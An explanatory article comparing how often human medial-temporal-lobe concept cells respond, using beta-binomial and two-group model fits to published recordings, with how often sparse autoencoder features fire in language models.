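# Do sparse autoencoder features fire with the same skewed distribution as human concept cells?

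## Concept cells, sparse autoencoder features and the question of a shared distribution

Concept cells are neurons in the human brain that respond to one particular person, place or thing, whether someone sees different photographs of it or reads or hears its name. They sit in the medial temporal lobe (MTL), a region central to memory that includes the hippocampus, entorhinal cortex, amygdala and parahippocampal cortex. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. It learns to represent that activity using a few features at a time from a very large set, and many of the features respond to something a person can name, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences.

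Concept cells and sparse autoencoder (SAE) features are both silent most of the time, and within each group some units fire far more often than others. Magyar (2015), in *Beta Distribution of Human MTL Neuron Sparsity*, fitted the human recordings with a strongly skewed distribution, in which most neurons respond to almost nothing and a small minority respond much more often. Whether the distribution for SAE features has the same shape is an open question. No published study appears to fit both kinds of data with one model, so any comparison has to draw on separate measurements.

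### Recording single neurons in people

The human data come from patients being evaluated for epilepsy surgery. Drugs fail to control seizures in about a quarter of patients with epilepsy, and surgeons may then consider removing the tissue where the seizures start. If scans and scalp recordings do not locate that tissue, surgeons implant thin electrodes deep in the brain, at sites chosen solely for clinical reasons, and monitor the patient for days or weeks. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers record single neurons during this period. Platinum-iridium wires 40 micrometres wide run inside each electrode, extend a few millimetres beyond its tip and pick up the electrical spikes of nearby neurons.

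One wire usually picks up several neurons at once, so software groups the spikes by shape, which is called spike sorting. Each group counts as a "unit", which may be one neuron or several that the software could not separate. Sorting matters a great deal for cells that rarely fire. On one wire, Rey and colleagues detected 17,439 spikes in 16 minutes. A unit with 1% of those spikes responded selectively to a picture of the Taj Mahal, and the unsorted recording would have hidden this response.

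The best-known result comes from *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, in which Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded 993 units in eight patients. They counted a unit as responding to a picture when its median spike count over six showings was at least two and exceeded its baseline average by five standard deviations. By this rule, 132 units responded to at least one picture. One of them, in the left hippocampus, fired to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and hardly at all to the other 80 pictures. A unit in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman (but not of other people dressed as Catwoman) and her written name.

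Of the 132 responsive units, 51 passed a statistical test of invariance, meaning that their firing separated the pictures of one person or thing from all other pictures better than it separated any of 99 randomly chosen sets. Only eight responded selectively to both a person and the person's written name, so few of the recorded units met the full definition of a concept cell. A later study added spoken names. More recently, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,433 neurons in patients who had learned a story, and found that the neurons for the story's concepts became active again during slow-wave sleep.

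### Screening and testing sessions

Because patients' time was limited, the experimenters ran two kinds of session to find such cells. A screening session, usually early in the morning, showed about 94 different pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects in shuffled order, six times each for one second at a time. The patient pressed a key to report whether each picture contained a face. The team then identified which pictures had driven which units and, within hours, ran a testing session with three to eight different views of each individual or object that had produced a response. The testing sessions had about 89 pictures on average but covered only about 14 individuals or objects. Other experiments use the testing session differently. Rey and colleagues, for example, showed the same few pictures 25 to 35 times each to find out whether the response weakens with repetition.

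Testing sessions can show whether a neuron's response is invariant, but not how often it responds to stimuli in general, because the experimenters chose stimuli that had already evoked responses. Comparing distributions requires each neuron's *response probability*, the chance that it responds above threshold to a randomly chosen stimulus. Screening sessions come closer to measuring this, but their stimuli aren't chosen at random either. The teams choose some of the pictures after interviewing the patient, and MTL neurons respond more readily to things that matter to the person, so the measured rates are probably too high.

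Quian Quiroga and colleagues report that responsive units fired to an average of about 3% of the pictures in both kinds of session. This average excludes the 861 units that didn't respond to any picture.

### Local, sparse and dense codes

These recordings bear on an older argument about how many neurons it takes to represent one thing. *Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) describes three possibilities. In a local code, each item has its own neuron or small set of neurons, used for nothing else, much as each key on a keyboard stands for one character. In a dense code, about half of all neurons are active for any item, and only the whole pattern identifies it. In a sparse code, which lies between the two, each item activates a small subset of neurons, and the subsets can overlap.

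These codes differ greatly in capacity. With 100 on-off neurons, a local code with one neuron per item can represent 100 items. A code with exactly five active neurons per item can represent about 75 million, and a dense code has 2<sup>100</sup> patterns, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. But dense patterns are hard to read out, and when two are superimposed they are hard to tell apart. Local codes are easy to read and keep memories from interfering with each other, but nothing learned about one item carries over to similar ones.

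The discoverers of concept cells argued against a local code, in which each cell stands for exactly one person or thing, although the cells appear to fit one at first. Eight of the 51 invariant units responded to two different individuals or objects. A person also knows many thousands of people and things, so if a cell stood for only one of them, a half-hour session with a hundred pictures would almost never include it. Rey and colleagues cite an estimate that each MTL neuron helps represent between 50 and 150 individuals or objects, which they regard as an upper bound. A direct test is not feasible because it would require recording from one cell while showing the patient a large fraction of everything they know (Magyar and Collins, 2014, *Two-population model for MTL neurons*).

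Foldiak and Endres also distinguish two quantities that are often confused under the word "sparse": the share of neurons active for a given stimulus, and the share of stimuli that activate a given neuron. For on-off neurons the two have the same average, but that average doesn't show how responses are distributed across neurons. Suppose 100 neurons are tested with 100 stimuli and 1% of the pairings produce a response. Each neuron might respond to one stimulus, or a single neuron might respond to all 100 while the other 99 stay silent.

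### From tangled neurons to a dictionary

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers, called the layer's *activations*, and each position in that list is roughly what people mean by an artificial neuron. Unlike Jennifer Aniston neurons, most of these neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

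Their leading explanation is *superposition*, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron. For example, three arrows can fit in a two-dimensional plane at 120 degrees to one another. If one feature is active, the activation lies along that feature's arrow and points partly away from the other two, so the active feature is clear. If all three are active at once, they cancel and the information is lost. Superposition therefore depends on features being rare enough that few are active at the same time.

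An SAE tries to reverse the process. Its *encoder* takes the activation vector $x$ for one token and computes a value $f_i$ for each of its *latents*, the entries of the dictionary. Each value is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. The *decoder* then rebuilds $x$ by adding up one fixed direction $d_i$ per latent, each scaled by $f_i$, together with a constant vector $b$. Training adjusts all the weights to make this loss small:

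$$L = \Big\lVert x - \Big(b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i\Big)\Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the *L1 penalty*, which grows with the total activation, so a latent stays on only where it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. The directions all have length one; otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate. Bricken and colleagues trained such autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

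A common alternative, *TopK*, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latents for each token, setting the rest to zero. Under L1, the number of active latents varies from token to token, and the designer controls it only indirectly, through $\lambda$. The penalty also shrinks the values of the latents that stay active. TopK fixes the number of active latents in advance, which also fixes the average *firing frequency*, the fraction of tokens on which a latent is active. With 32 active latents out of 32,768, the average latent must fire on about one token in a thousand, whatever the language model has learned. The designer doesn't directly set how firing is distributed among the latents, so the spread is more interesting to compare with neurons than the average.

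SAE features resemble biological neurons partly because SAEs descend from work in neuroscience. In the 1990s Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a network on natural images with an objective that rewarded both accurate reconstruction and sparse activity, and obtained units resembling cells in the primary visual cortex. Bricken (2025), in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, a Harvard doctoral thesis that includes the 2023 SAE study, acknowledges this influence and predicts that the method will probably work on brain recordings too. His adviser was Gabriel Kreiman, who co-wrote the 2005 concept-cell paper. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, propose a single theory of how to recover interpretable features from both brains and artificial networks. Because SAEs are designed to produce sparse features, sparsity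 alone is poor evidence that they have converged with the brain.

### Skewed distributions and power laws

Some quantities, such as human height, have a typical size. Newman notes in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that the tallest man on record was less than five times as tall as the shortest. In contrast, the largest city in the United States has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest. Most places are small, a few very large cities hold much of the population, and few people live in a city close to the average size. A distribution like this, with most values low and a long tail to the right, is *skewed*.

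A *power law* is one specific kind of skew. The density of cases at value $x$ is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the exponent; when $x$ is a firing probability, $\alpha$ is the *density exponent*. Take 300 units whose firing probabilities run from 0.0001 to 0.1 with $\alpha = 1$. Every tenfold step then contains the same number of units:

| Firing probability | Units if α = 1 | Units if α = 2 |
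|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.001 | 100 | 270 |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 | 27 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 100 | 3 |

In the $\alpha = 1$ column, the average probability is about 0.014, the median is about 0.003, and the 100 most active units produce 90% of all the firing. An ordinary histogram with bars 0.01 wide would put 200 of the 300 units in the first bar, hiding the difference between a unit that fires once in 110 opportunities and one that fires once in 10,000. A logarithmic axis shows this difference because it gives each tenfold step the same width. When both axes are logarithmic, a power law becomes a straight line with slope $-\alpha$.

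Most MTL units, however, respond to none of the pictures shown, and zero cannot be plotted on a logarithmic axis. A neuron that stays silent through 100 pictures might respond to one picture in 200 or one in 100,000, so its position has to be estimated with a statistical model. This problem is worst when $\alpha$ is near 1, which is about the value Magyar's fit gives for the human data at low probabilities. At that value, each further tenfold decrease in probability adds another 100 units to the example, without end, so the power law must break down somewhere above zero. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) note in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* that a power law cannot hold all the way down to zero, and that an exponent of 1 or less also requires an upper limit, which is 1 for probabilities.

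A straight-looking line is also weak evidence of a power law. Newman drew a million numbers from a power law with exponent 2.5, fitted a line to the logarithmic histogram in the usual way and got an exponent of 2.26. Clauset and colleagues recommend a different fitting method, a test of whether the fit is acceptable, and a comparison with rival curves. Even then, in their view, one can conclude at most that the data are consistent with a power law.

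### Two questions in one

Part of the comparison is whether response probabilities across MTL neurons and firing frequencies across SAE latents follow the same kind of curve, with similar exponents over a similar range. The answer depends on how one converts between a picture shown on a screen for a second and a token in a document, which are very different opportunities to fire. It also depends on which units are sampled. The human distribution covers all recorded units, not just concept cells, and most of them never responded to anything. The fair comparison is therefore with a whole SAE dictionary, including the latents nobody can interpret.

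The other part of the question is whether matching distributions would justify treating SAE features as the units in which to explain a language model, as some neuroscientists treat concept cells as building blocks of memory. Firing frequency alone would not justify this, because it doesn't show whether a latent responds to one thing or several. A latent that responds to two unrelated things, each found in one token per thousand, fires about as often as a latent for a single thing found in one token per five hundred. A latent for commas would fire very often even though it responds to only one thing.

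Bricken and colleagues give a sharper example of why sparse firing does not imply a single meaning, drawn from their attempts to build language models without superposition. In it, a model has one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive, equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token. The model's average prediction error is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even without superposition. SAEs minimise squared error, which need not favour mixing features in this way, so the example does not show that SAE latents are polysemantic.

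## Estimating how often neurons in the medial temporal lobe respond

A session of about a hundred pictures is too short to measure the response probability of a single neuron that rarely responds. Recording from a thousand such neurons gives more information, because a few will happen to respond. The proportions of neurons that respond to no pictures, one picture, two pictures and so on depend on how response probabilities are distributed across the population.

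Psychological testing has the same problem, which *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) traces to work by F. Lord in the 1960s. Each test-taker has an unknown chance of answering a question correctly, and a short test measures that chance badly. But with enough test-takers, one can estimate the distribution of these chances without knowing any one person's.

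### The counts

The later estimates all use recordings that Mormann, Kornblith and colleagues (2008) made from 3,278 units in 35 patients over 96 sessions, with about 97 pictures per session. Their paper, *Latency and Selectivity of Single Neurons Indicate Hierarchical Processing*, graphs how many units responded to each number of pictures. Magyar and Collins read the counts off those graphs, and Magyar reused them. The counts may be slightly off, because the resulting table has 412 units with at least one response and Mormann and colleagues report 398.

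In the hippocampus, 1,019 of the 1,194 units responded to no picture. Another 113 responded to one, 30 to two, 17 to three and 15 to between four and 12. In total, there were 304 responses in about 116,000 pairings of a unit with a picture, or 0.26%. Among the 175 units that responded to at least one picture, the rate was 1.8%. Rey and colleagues give 1 to 3% as the usual figure for these cells, which is right for units that respond but about seven times too high for hippocampal units in general.

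### One shared probability

The simplest model gives every neuron the same response probability $p$. The chance of responding to exactly $k$ of $S$ pictures is then binomial:

$$P(k) = \binom{S}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{S-k}$$

For the hippocampus, $p = 0.0026$ fits best. At that value, the probability that a neuron stays silent through all 97 pictures is $0.9974^{97}$, or about 0.78. The formula therefore predicts 928 silent units, 235 with one response, 29 with two and 2 with three. The real data have more silent units, half as many with one response and about seven times as many with three.

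No other value of $p$ helps. Magyar and Collins point out that a value high enough to produce the units with several responses leaves too few silent ones. They measure the misfit with $\chi^2$, which is the squared difference between the observed and predicted counts, divided by the predicted count and summed over each number of responses. For a good model, $\chi^2$ should be roughly the number of counts compared minus the number of parameters fitted, or about 2 to 4 here. For the shared-probability model, it is about 510 in the hippocampus and between 250 and 480 in the other three regions.

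The group that made the recordings had used this model. In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues analysed 1,425 units from 34 sessions and estimated an average response probability of 0.54%, with 0.23% as the most likely single value. The estimate that each neuron helps represent 50 to 150 things comes from the 0.54% figure. At 0.54%, a typical session with 42 units and 88 pictures should have about 16 responsive units, which together respond to about 18 pictures. The actual sessions averaged 8 responsive units, which together responded to 16 pictures. At 0.23%, the model predicts the right number of responsive units but only about 8 pictures. If response probabilities are unequal, one would expect fewer responsive units than the model predicts, each responding to more pictures, as in these sessions. Waydo and colleagues nevertheless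 thought their model agreed very well with the data, allowing for differences in session size.

The estimate also depends on how a response is defined. Lowering the threshold from five standard deviations above baseline to three raises their average estimate from 0.54% to 1.2%, and at lower thresholds many of the "responses" are random fluctuations.

Other definitions of sparseness can differ even more. A common one, due to Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls, uses no threshold. It divides the square of a neuron's average firing rate by the average of its squared rates:

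$$a_{TR} = \frac{\langle r \rangle^2}{\langle r^2 \rangle}$$

For a neuron that is either fully on or completely silent, $a_{TR}$ equals the response probability. But if a neuron fires once a second for 99 pictures and 20 times a second for one, its response probability by the threshold definition is 1%, while $a_{TR}$ is 28%, because the weak background firing makes up most of the average rate. Magyar and Collins use this effect to explain how studies of monkey hippocampus could report a sparseness of about 34% when the human figures are below 1%.

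### Two groups of neurons

Collins and Jin, in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, had already dropped the shared probability in 2006. ("Grandmother cell" is an old nickname for a neuron that stands for exactly one person or thing.) They wrote the response counts as an average over an unknown distribution $D(p)$ of response probabilities:

$$P(k) = \int_0^1 D(p) \binom{S}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{S-k}\, dp$$

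This holds for any $D$, provided the neurons and pictures are random samples. All the models below are choices of $D$.

Collins and Jin modelled the neurons as two groups. From summary figures that Quian Quiroga and colleagues published in 2005, they estimated that about 5% of neurons respond to 4% of pictures and the other 95% to about 0.02%. They fitted three parameters to three numbers, so they had no data left to test the model. One of the three numbers is also doubtful. Collins and Jin took 51 units to have responded to a single picture, but 51 is the number of units that Quian Quiroga and colleagues classed as invariant, which is a different property.

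The 2008 counts allowed Magyar and Collins to test the two-group model properly, starting from a simpler version with an active group and a group that never responds. In the hippocampus, this version put 21% of units in the active group, responding to 1.3% of pictures, and lowered $\chi^2$ from 510 to 20. The fit was still poor, because the model predicted too few units with one response and almost twice as many with two as were observed. They then let the second group respond occasionally. The best fit has 6% of units responding to 2.6% of pictures and 94% responding to 0.1%, with a $\chi^2$ of 2.3.

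The 0.1% estimate for the great majority of neurons depends almost entirely on one count, the number of units with exactly one response. Nearly all the units with two or more responses belong to the active group, so they determine its size and response probability. The active group should then also produce about 14 units with exactly one response. The data contain 113, so the other 99 or so must come from the remaining 1,122 units, and 99 responses in 1,122 × 97 opportunities is about 0.1%. Magyar and Collins accordingly describe this figure as a weighted average over neurons that may differ a lot among themselves.

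The model fits the other regions less well. Its $\chi^2$ is 3.7 in the entorhinal cortex, but 14 in the amygdala and 20 in the parahippocampal cortex. The parahippocampal cortex is closest to the visual input, and Mormann and colleagues found that its neurons respond earlier and less selectively than neurons in the other regions.

The two groups are not necessarily two types of cell. Magyar and Collins doubt that they correspond to the main anatomical types, and suggest that a neuron's group may depend on the stimuli used. For example, a neuron that almost never responds to pictures of famous people might respond often to tunes.

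### A continuous spread

Magyar replaced the two groups with a beta distribution, a standard choice for a quantity that is itself a probability:

$$D(p) = \frac{p^{\,a-1}(1-p)^{\,b-1}}{B(a,b)}$$

Here $B(a,b)$ is a constant that makes the density integrate to one. When $a$ is small and $b$ is large, the density near zero is proportional to $p^{-(1-a)}$, a power law with density exponent $1-a$. The other factor behaves like $e^{-bp}$ and cuts off the power law at around $p = 1/b$. For the hippocampus, Magyar found $a = 0.17$ and $b = 66$, which gives an exponent of 0.83 and a cutoff near 1.5%.

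Putting this $D(p)$ into the integral gives the beta-binomial distribution:

$$P(k) = \binom{S}{k}\frac{B(a+k,\; b+S-k)}{B(a,b)}$$

It is easy to work out one step at a time. The chance of no response is close to $(b/(b+S))^a = (66/163)^{0.17}$, or about 0.857, which predicts 1,023 silent units. Each later count follows from the one before:

$$\frac{P(k+1)}{P(k)} = \frac{S-k}{k+1}\cdot\frac{a+k}{b+S-k-1}$$

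For one response the ratio is 97 × 0.17 / 162 = 0.102, so the prediction is 104 units. The next two steps give 36 and 16. The predictions of all four models for the hippocampus, worked out from the published parameters, are:

| Pictures responded to | Recorded units | One shared probability | Active and silent groups | Two active groups | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,019 | 928 | 1,014 | 1,024 | 1,023 |
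| 1 | 113 | 235 | 90 | 113 | 104 |
| 2 | 30 | 29 | 57 | 23 | 36 |
| 3 | 17 | 2 | 24 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| 5 or more | 8 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 7 |

The last two columns both fit the data reasonably well. They differ most at two responses, where the recorded count is about halfway between their values.

The case for the beta-binomial is stronger across regions, because it has two parameters to the two-group model's three and fits the amygdala and parahippocampal cortex better. The table gives Magyar's parameters for each region, first treating every unit as one neuron and then allowing for units that contain two. The mean comes from the second version.

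| Region | Units | Units with a response | $a$, $b$ (one neuron) | $\chi^2$ | $a$, $b$ (some with two) | $\chi^2$ | Mean response probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 1,194 | 175 | 0.17, 66 | 6.1 | 0.11, 67 | 2.1 | 0.0016 |
| Entorhinal cortex | 844 | 83 | 0.08, 36 | 1.9 | 0.05, 36 | 0.56 | 0.0015 |
| Amygdala | 947 | 105 | 0.09, 34 | 8.6 | 0.05, 34 | 5.2 | 0.0015 |
| Parahippocampal cortex | 293 | 49 | 0.08, 12 | 3.3 | 0.05, 13 | 2.7 | 0.0040 |

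These $\chi^2$ values are only a rough guide. According to the paper's text, they cover the counts from zero to four responses, but a caption gives the range as one to ten. The published parameters also don't reproduce all of the values. For the hippocampus, they give a $\chi^2$ of about 2 over one to five responses, but the reported value is 6.1. The range matters most in the entorhinal cortex, where eight units responded to exactly five pictures and the one-neuron fit predicts three. Including that count would add about 8 to the reported value of 1.9.

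All the fits also pool patients and sessions, so any difference between patients looks like a difference between neurons. In Waydo and colleagues' data, the best estimates for single sessions ranged from 0.16% to 1.64%. Some of that range is due to chance, but some of the skew could come from sessions in which most units were more responsive, perhaps because the pictures suited the patient or the electrodes were in a different place.

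We can also use the fitted beta model to estimate a single unit's response probability. If the unit responds to $k$ of $S$ pictures, its expected response probability is $(a+k)/(a+b+S)$. For a hippocampal unit with one response, this is 0.7%, lower than the raw rate of 1 in 97, because the unit is more likely to be a neuron that rarely responds and happened to respond once than a typical neuron with a 1% response probability. For a unit with no responses, the estimate is 0.1%.

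### Units with two neurons, and neurons that never fire

Many units contain more than one neuron. The 2005 study classed only 343 of its 993 units as single neurons, so Magyar and Collins and then Magyar assumed that 34% of units hold one neuron and 66% hold exactly two. A two-neuron unit responds when either neuron does:

$$p_{\text{unit}} = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

When both probabilities are small, this is nearly $p_1 + p_2$. The units therefore appear to respond more often than the neurons in them, so any correction has to lower the estimate of how often the neurons respond.

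In the two-group model, the response probability of the quiet majority in the hippocampus falls from 0.1% to 0.06%, and the active group shrinks from 6% to 4% of neurons. In the beta model, $a$ falls from 0.17 to 0.11, while $b$ hardly changes. This is because, for small probabilities, adding two independent draws from the same beta distribution gives roughly another beta distribution with $a$ doubled and $b$ the same. With an average of 1.66 neurons per unit, $a$ for neurons should be about 0.17 / 1.66 = 0.10, close to the fitted 0.11.

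The figure of two neurons per multi-neuron unit is convenient but was not measured. Collins and Jin assumed an average of 2.5, which would lower $a$ to about 0.09 by the same arithmetic.

Neurons that fire no spikes at all during the recording are a bigger problem, because spike sorting can't find them. The 1,019 hippocampal units with no response did fire spikes, but never enough in response to a picture. Waydo and colleagues cite an estimate that 120 to 140 neurons lie within range of a tetrode, a bundle of four fine wires, in one part of the hippocampus, but they typically found only one to five units per electrode. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain*, a more recent study, gives the same bias as a reason not to read much into absolute sparseness values. Comparisons between brain regions are safer, since the same recording and sorting methods apply to each.

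To see how much this could matter, Magyar added ten silent neurons to the hippocampal zero-response count for every neuron recorded. The refitted values are $a = 0.007$ and $b = 55$, and the density exponent rises to 0.993. The fit is good, with a $\chi^2$ of 1.2, but the factor of ten is a guess. Collins and Jin estimated a factor of about 30 from the same kind of evidence. It also isn't clear that silent neurons belong on the same curve as the others. Some may have a different function, in which case a separate group at exactly zero would describe them better than a very small $a$.

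Silent neurons have a simpler effect in the two-group model. If counting them makes the total number of neurons ten times larger, the active group's share falls to a tenth of what it was, and the quiet majority responds a tenth as often. The active group's response probability stays the same because its members usually respond to several pictures and rarely go undetected.

### The low end of the distribution

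The corrections change the mean by less than a factor of about 20, but they change the typical neuron far more. For small $a$, the share of neurons with a response probability below some small value $x$ is approximately

$$F(x) \approx \frac{(bx)^a}{\Gamma(1+a)}$$

where the gamma function $\Gamma(1+a)$ is between 0.92 and 1 for all these fits. Setting the share to one half gives the median:

$$x_{\text{median}} \approx \frac{1}{b}\left(\frac{\Gamma(1+a)}{2}\right)^{1/a}$$

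The problem is that the exponent $1/a$ varies widely between fits. A number slightly below one half is raised to the power of about 6 in the first fit, 9 in the second and 143 in the third.

| Model of the hippocampus | Density exponent | Median response probability | Neurons below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two active groups | none | 0.001 | none |
| Beta, one neuron per unit | 0.83 | 0.00016 | 46% |
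| Beta, some units with two neurons | 0.89 | 0.000017 | 61% |
| Beta, with silent neurons added | 0.993 | about 10<sup>−45</sup> | 97% |

The median neuron responds to one picture in 1,000 in the first row, one in 6,000 in the second and one in 60,000 in the third. In the last row it responds to about one in 10<sup>45</sup>, which is effectively never, since someone who saw a new picture every second for 80 years would see only about 2.5 billion.

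We can't tell from the data which of these is right. In the second row, 46% of the 1,194 units, or about 550, have response probabilities below one in 10,000. Together, these units should produce about 0.8 responses over a whole session, so the counts would look the same if none of them ever responded.

This weakens the evidence that the distribution is close to a power law. Magyar reports that about 95% of neurons lie in the range where the fitted curve is nearly straight on logarithmic axes. But that range ends at a response rate of about 1.5%, and the smallest nonzero rate that one unit can show in 97 pictures is about 1%. Almost all of the straight part is therefore below what the experiment can measure for any individual neuron. The curve is straight there because the beta formula is a power law in that range. The recordings support a low average response rate and a wide spread, but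 they provide very little evidence for a particular exponent.

Magyar acknowledges that the two-group model and the beta distribution both fit the data from the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex, even though they are radically different. The shape at low probabilities depends mostly on how many units had zero or one response. He warns that the exact form "should not be taken too literally", and expects other continuous distributions to fit as well. He also draws parallels with rat place cells and with rich-get-richer growth, but these parallels depend partly on the same uncertain shape.

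Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, proved a general limit on how accurately one can estimate the distribution of response probabilities across units. If each unit gets $t$ trials, even the best method leaves an error of order $1/t$, however many units are recorded. Using each unit's observed rate leaves a larger error, of order $1/\sqrt{t}$. They measure error by how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn the estimated distribution into the true one. With 97 pictures, $1/t$ is about 0.01, whereas changing the response probability of half of all neurons from 0.001 to zero shifts the distribution by only 0.0005. The theorem describes the worst case and leaves out a constant, so it doesn't give error bars for the hippocampus, but it suggests that recording more neurons can't make up for showing too few pictures.

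Newer recordings are larger mainly in the number of neurons. *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons* (Reber, Bausch and colleagues, 2019) reports recordings from 4,917 units in 25 patients, who each saw 100 pictures. The two-group model and the beta-binomial predict different numbers of units with exactly two responses, so that many units could help tell the models apart. But 100 pictures per patient would reveal little about neurons that respond to one picture in 10,000.

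Showing more pictures would make it much easier to tell the two models apart. Collins and Jin calculated their model's predictions for 500 pictures, and the same can be done with the hippocampal fits. Out of 1,194 units, the two-group model predicts about 341 with exactly one response, and the beta-binomial predicts about 125. For exactly five responses, the two-group model predicts fewer than one unit, and the beta-binomial predicts about 21. The two-group model then has a second peak at around 13 responses, while the beta-binomial keeps falling. The patients' time limits how many pictures can be shown, since showing 97 pictures six times each already takes 582 presentations, and 500 pictures would take 3,000.

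False positives could also distort the estimates for neurons that rarely respond. Magyar and Collins note that the threshold only works if random crossings are much rarer than real responses. For the quiet majority, real responses occur about once in a thousand pictures. A false-positive rate of one in a thousand would produce about 116 responses in the hippocampal data, as many as there are units with one response. Nearly silent neurons don't have bell-shaped spike counts, so the false-positive rate has to be measured. If they did, a threshold of five standard deviations would give a rate of only about three in ten million. Any false positives would mean that the quiet majority respond even less often than the fits suggest.

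### Which neurons the fits describe

These fits cover all recorded units, few of which are known to be concept cells. In a study of memory during sleep, Niediek and colleagues found 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, but only 86 of these also responded to the written name of what the picture showed. They add that any of their unresponsive units might have qualified as a concept cell if the right concept had been among the pictures.

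A distribution for concept cells alone would therefore be hard to estimate. Many of them are probably among the silent units, where nobody can identify them. And if the definition requires a response to exactly one picture, as it did in that study, all concept cells have the same response count, so the counts can't show any skew.

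## Measuring how often sparse autoencoder features fire

Researchers can run a language model on a hundred million tokens, whereas a patient can look at only about a hundred pictures in a session. They can therefore count how often each SAE latent fires, instead of inferring the distribution of firing frequencies from a few responses per unit, as they do for neurons. The result still depends on what they count, and it depends heavily on how they trained the SAE.

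### How the counting works

Researchers must first choose the text on which to count firings, because a latent for Arabic script will fire far more often on Arabic newspapers than on computer code. They usually choose the kind of text they used for training. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, used 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 51 million tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, used 100 million tokens of web text for the SAEs they trained themselves. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, used only 100,000 tokens.

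The second choice is what counts as firing. Bricken and colleagues count any value above zero, as do Peter and Søgaard. The rule for neurons is much stricter and requires a response well above the neuron's background activity. Under the looser rule, the Arabic-script latent in the 2023 study also fires on other text. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. When the latent is barely active, only 25% of the tokens are Arabic, compared with 98% when its value is above 5. A higher threshold would give this latent a lower firing frequency and a clearer meaning.

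Some tokens don't represent text, such as those that mark the start and end of a sequence or pad short ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope as released SAE collections that exclude these tokens. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) instead describes a filter that removes extremely large activation vectors during training. In two of the Qwen models, these vectors come mostly from the first token of a sequence. Such exclusions can greatly change a latent's measured frequency. For example, a latent that fires only on the first token of each 1,024-token sequence has a frequency of about 0.001, but it appears dead if first tokens are excluded from the count.

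A latent's firing frequency is the number of tokens on which it fired divided by the total number of tokens $T$. Latents that never fired are counted separately as dead. The others go into a histogram of the logarithm of frequency, in which a power law with a density exponent of 1 gives bars of equal height.

### What a sample of tokens can resolve

A latent with firing frequency $p$ fires about $pT$ times in $T$ tokens. If each token is an independent trial, the chance that it never fires is

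$$(1-p)^T \approx e^{-pT}$$

A latent that fires on average once per sample ($p = 1/T$) has a 37% chance of not firing at all, so it will often look dead. That chance falls below 5% only when $p$ is above about $3/T$. A count of 100 firings has a random error of about 10%, so measuring a frequency that accurately requires $p$ to be at least $100/T$.

| Tokens counted | Lowest nonzero frequency | Frequency measurable to about 10% |
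|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 51 million | 1 in 51 million | 1 in 510,000 |
| 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |

For a neuron tested with 97 pictures, the lowest nonzero firing rate we can measure is about 1 in 100. If we count how often a feature fires over 100 million tokens, we can measure rates a million times lower.

Tokens aren't independent, however, because a document in Arabic is usually Arabic throughout. If 0.13% of a corpus is Arabic, all of it in whole sequences of 512 tokens, then a sample of 100,000 tokens, or about 195 sequences, has a 78% chance of containing no Arabic. If one sequence is Arabic, Arabic makes up 0.5% of the sample, four times its true share. If tokens were independent, the sample would contain about 130 Arabic tokens, with an error of only about 9%. For latents tied to a topic or language, the number of documents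 therefore matters more than the number of tokens.

### The 2023 histograms

Bricken and colleagues published histograms of how often features fire for all the SAEs they trained on one of their two small language models. Many of the histograms have two peaks. In a run called A/16, one peak is near 10<sup>−7</sup>, or one token in ten million, and the other is near 10<sup>−5</sup>. The second peak may be two peaks, one near 10<sup>−5</sup> and another near 10<sup>−3</sup>.

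Almost all the latents in the upper cluster were interpretable and almost none in the lower one were, although Bricken and colleagues call this an anecdotal judgement. In small experiments, there was often a clean gap between the clusters. In runs with many latents and a strong sparsity penalty, the clusters often overlapped, but they could still be told apart by the constant added in each latent's encoder and by how closely its encoder and decoder directions agreed. The researchers named the lower cluster the *ultralow density cluster* and concluded that it was probably an artefact of SAE training and did not reflect anything in the language model.

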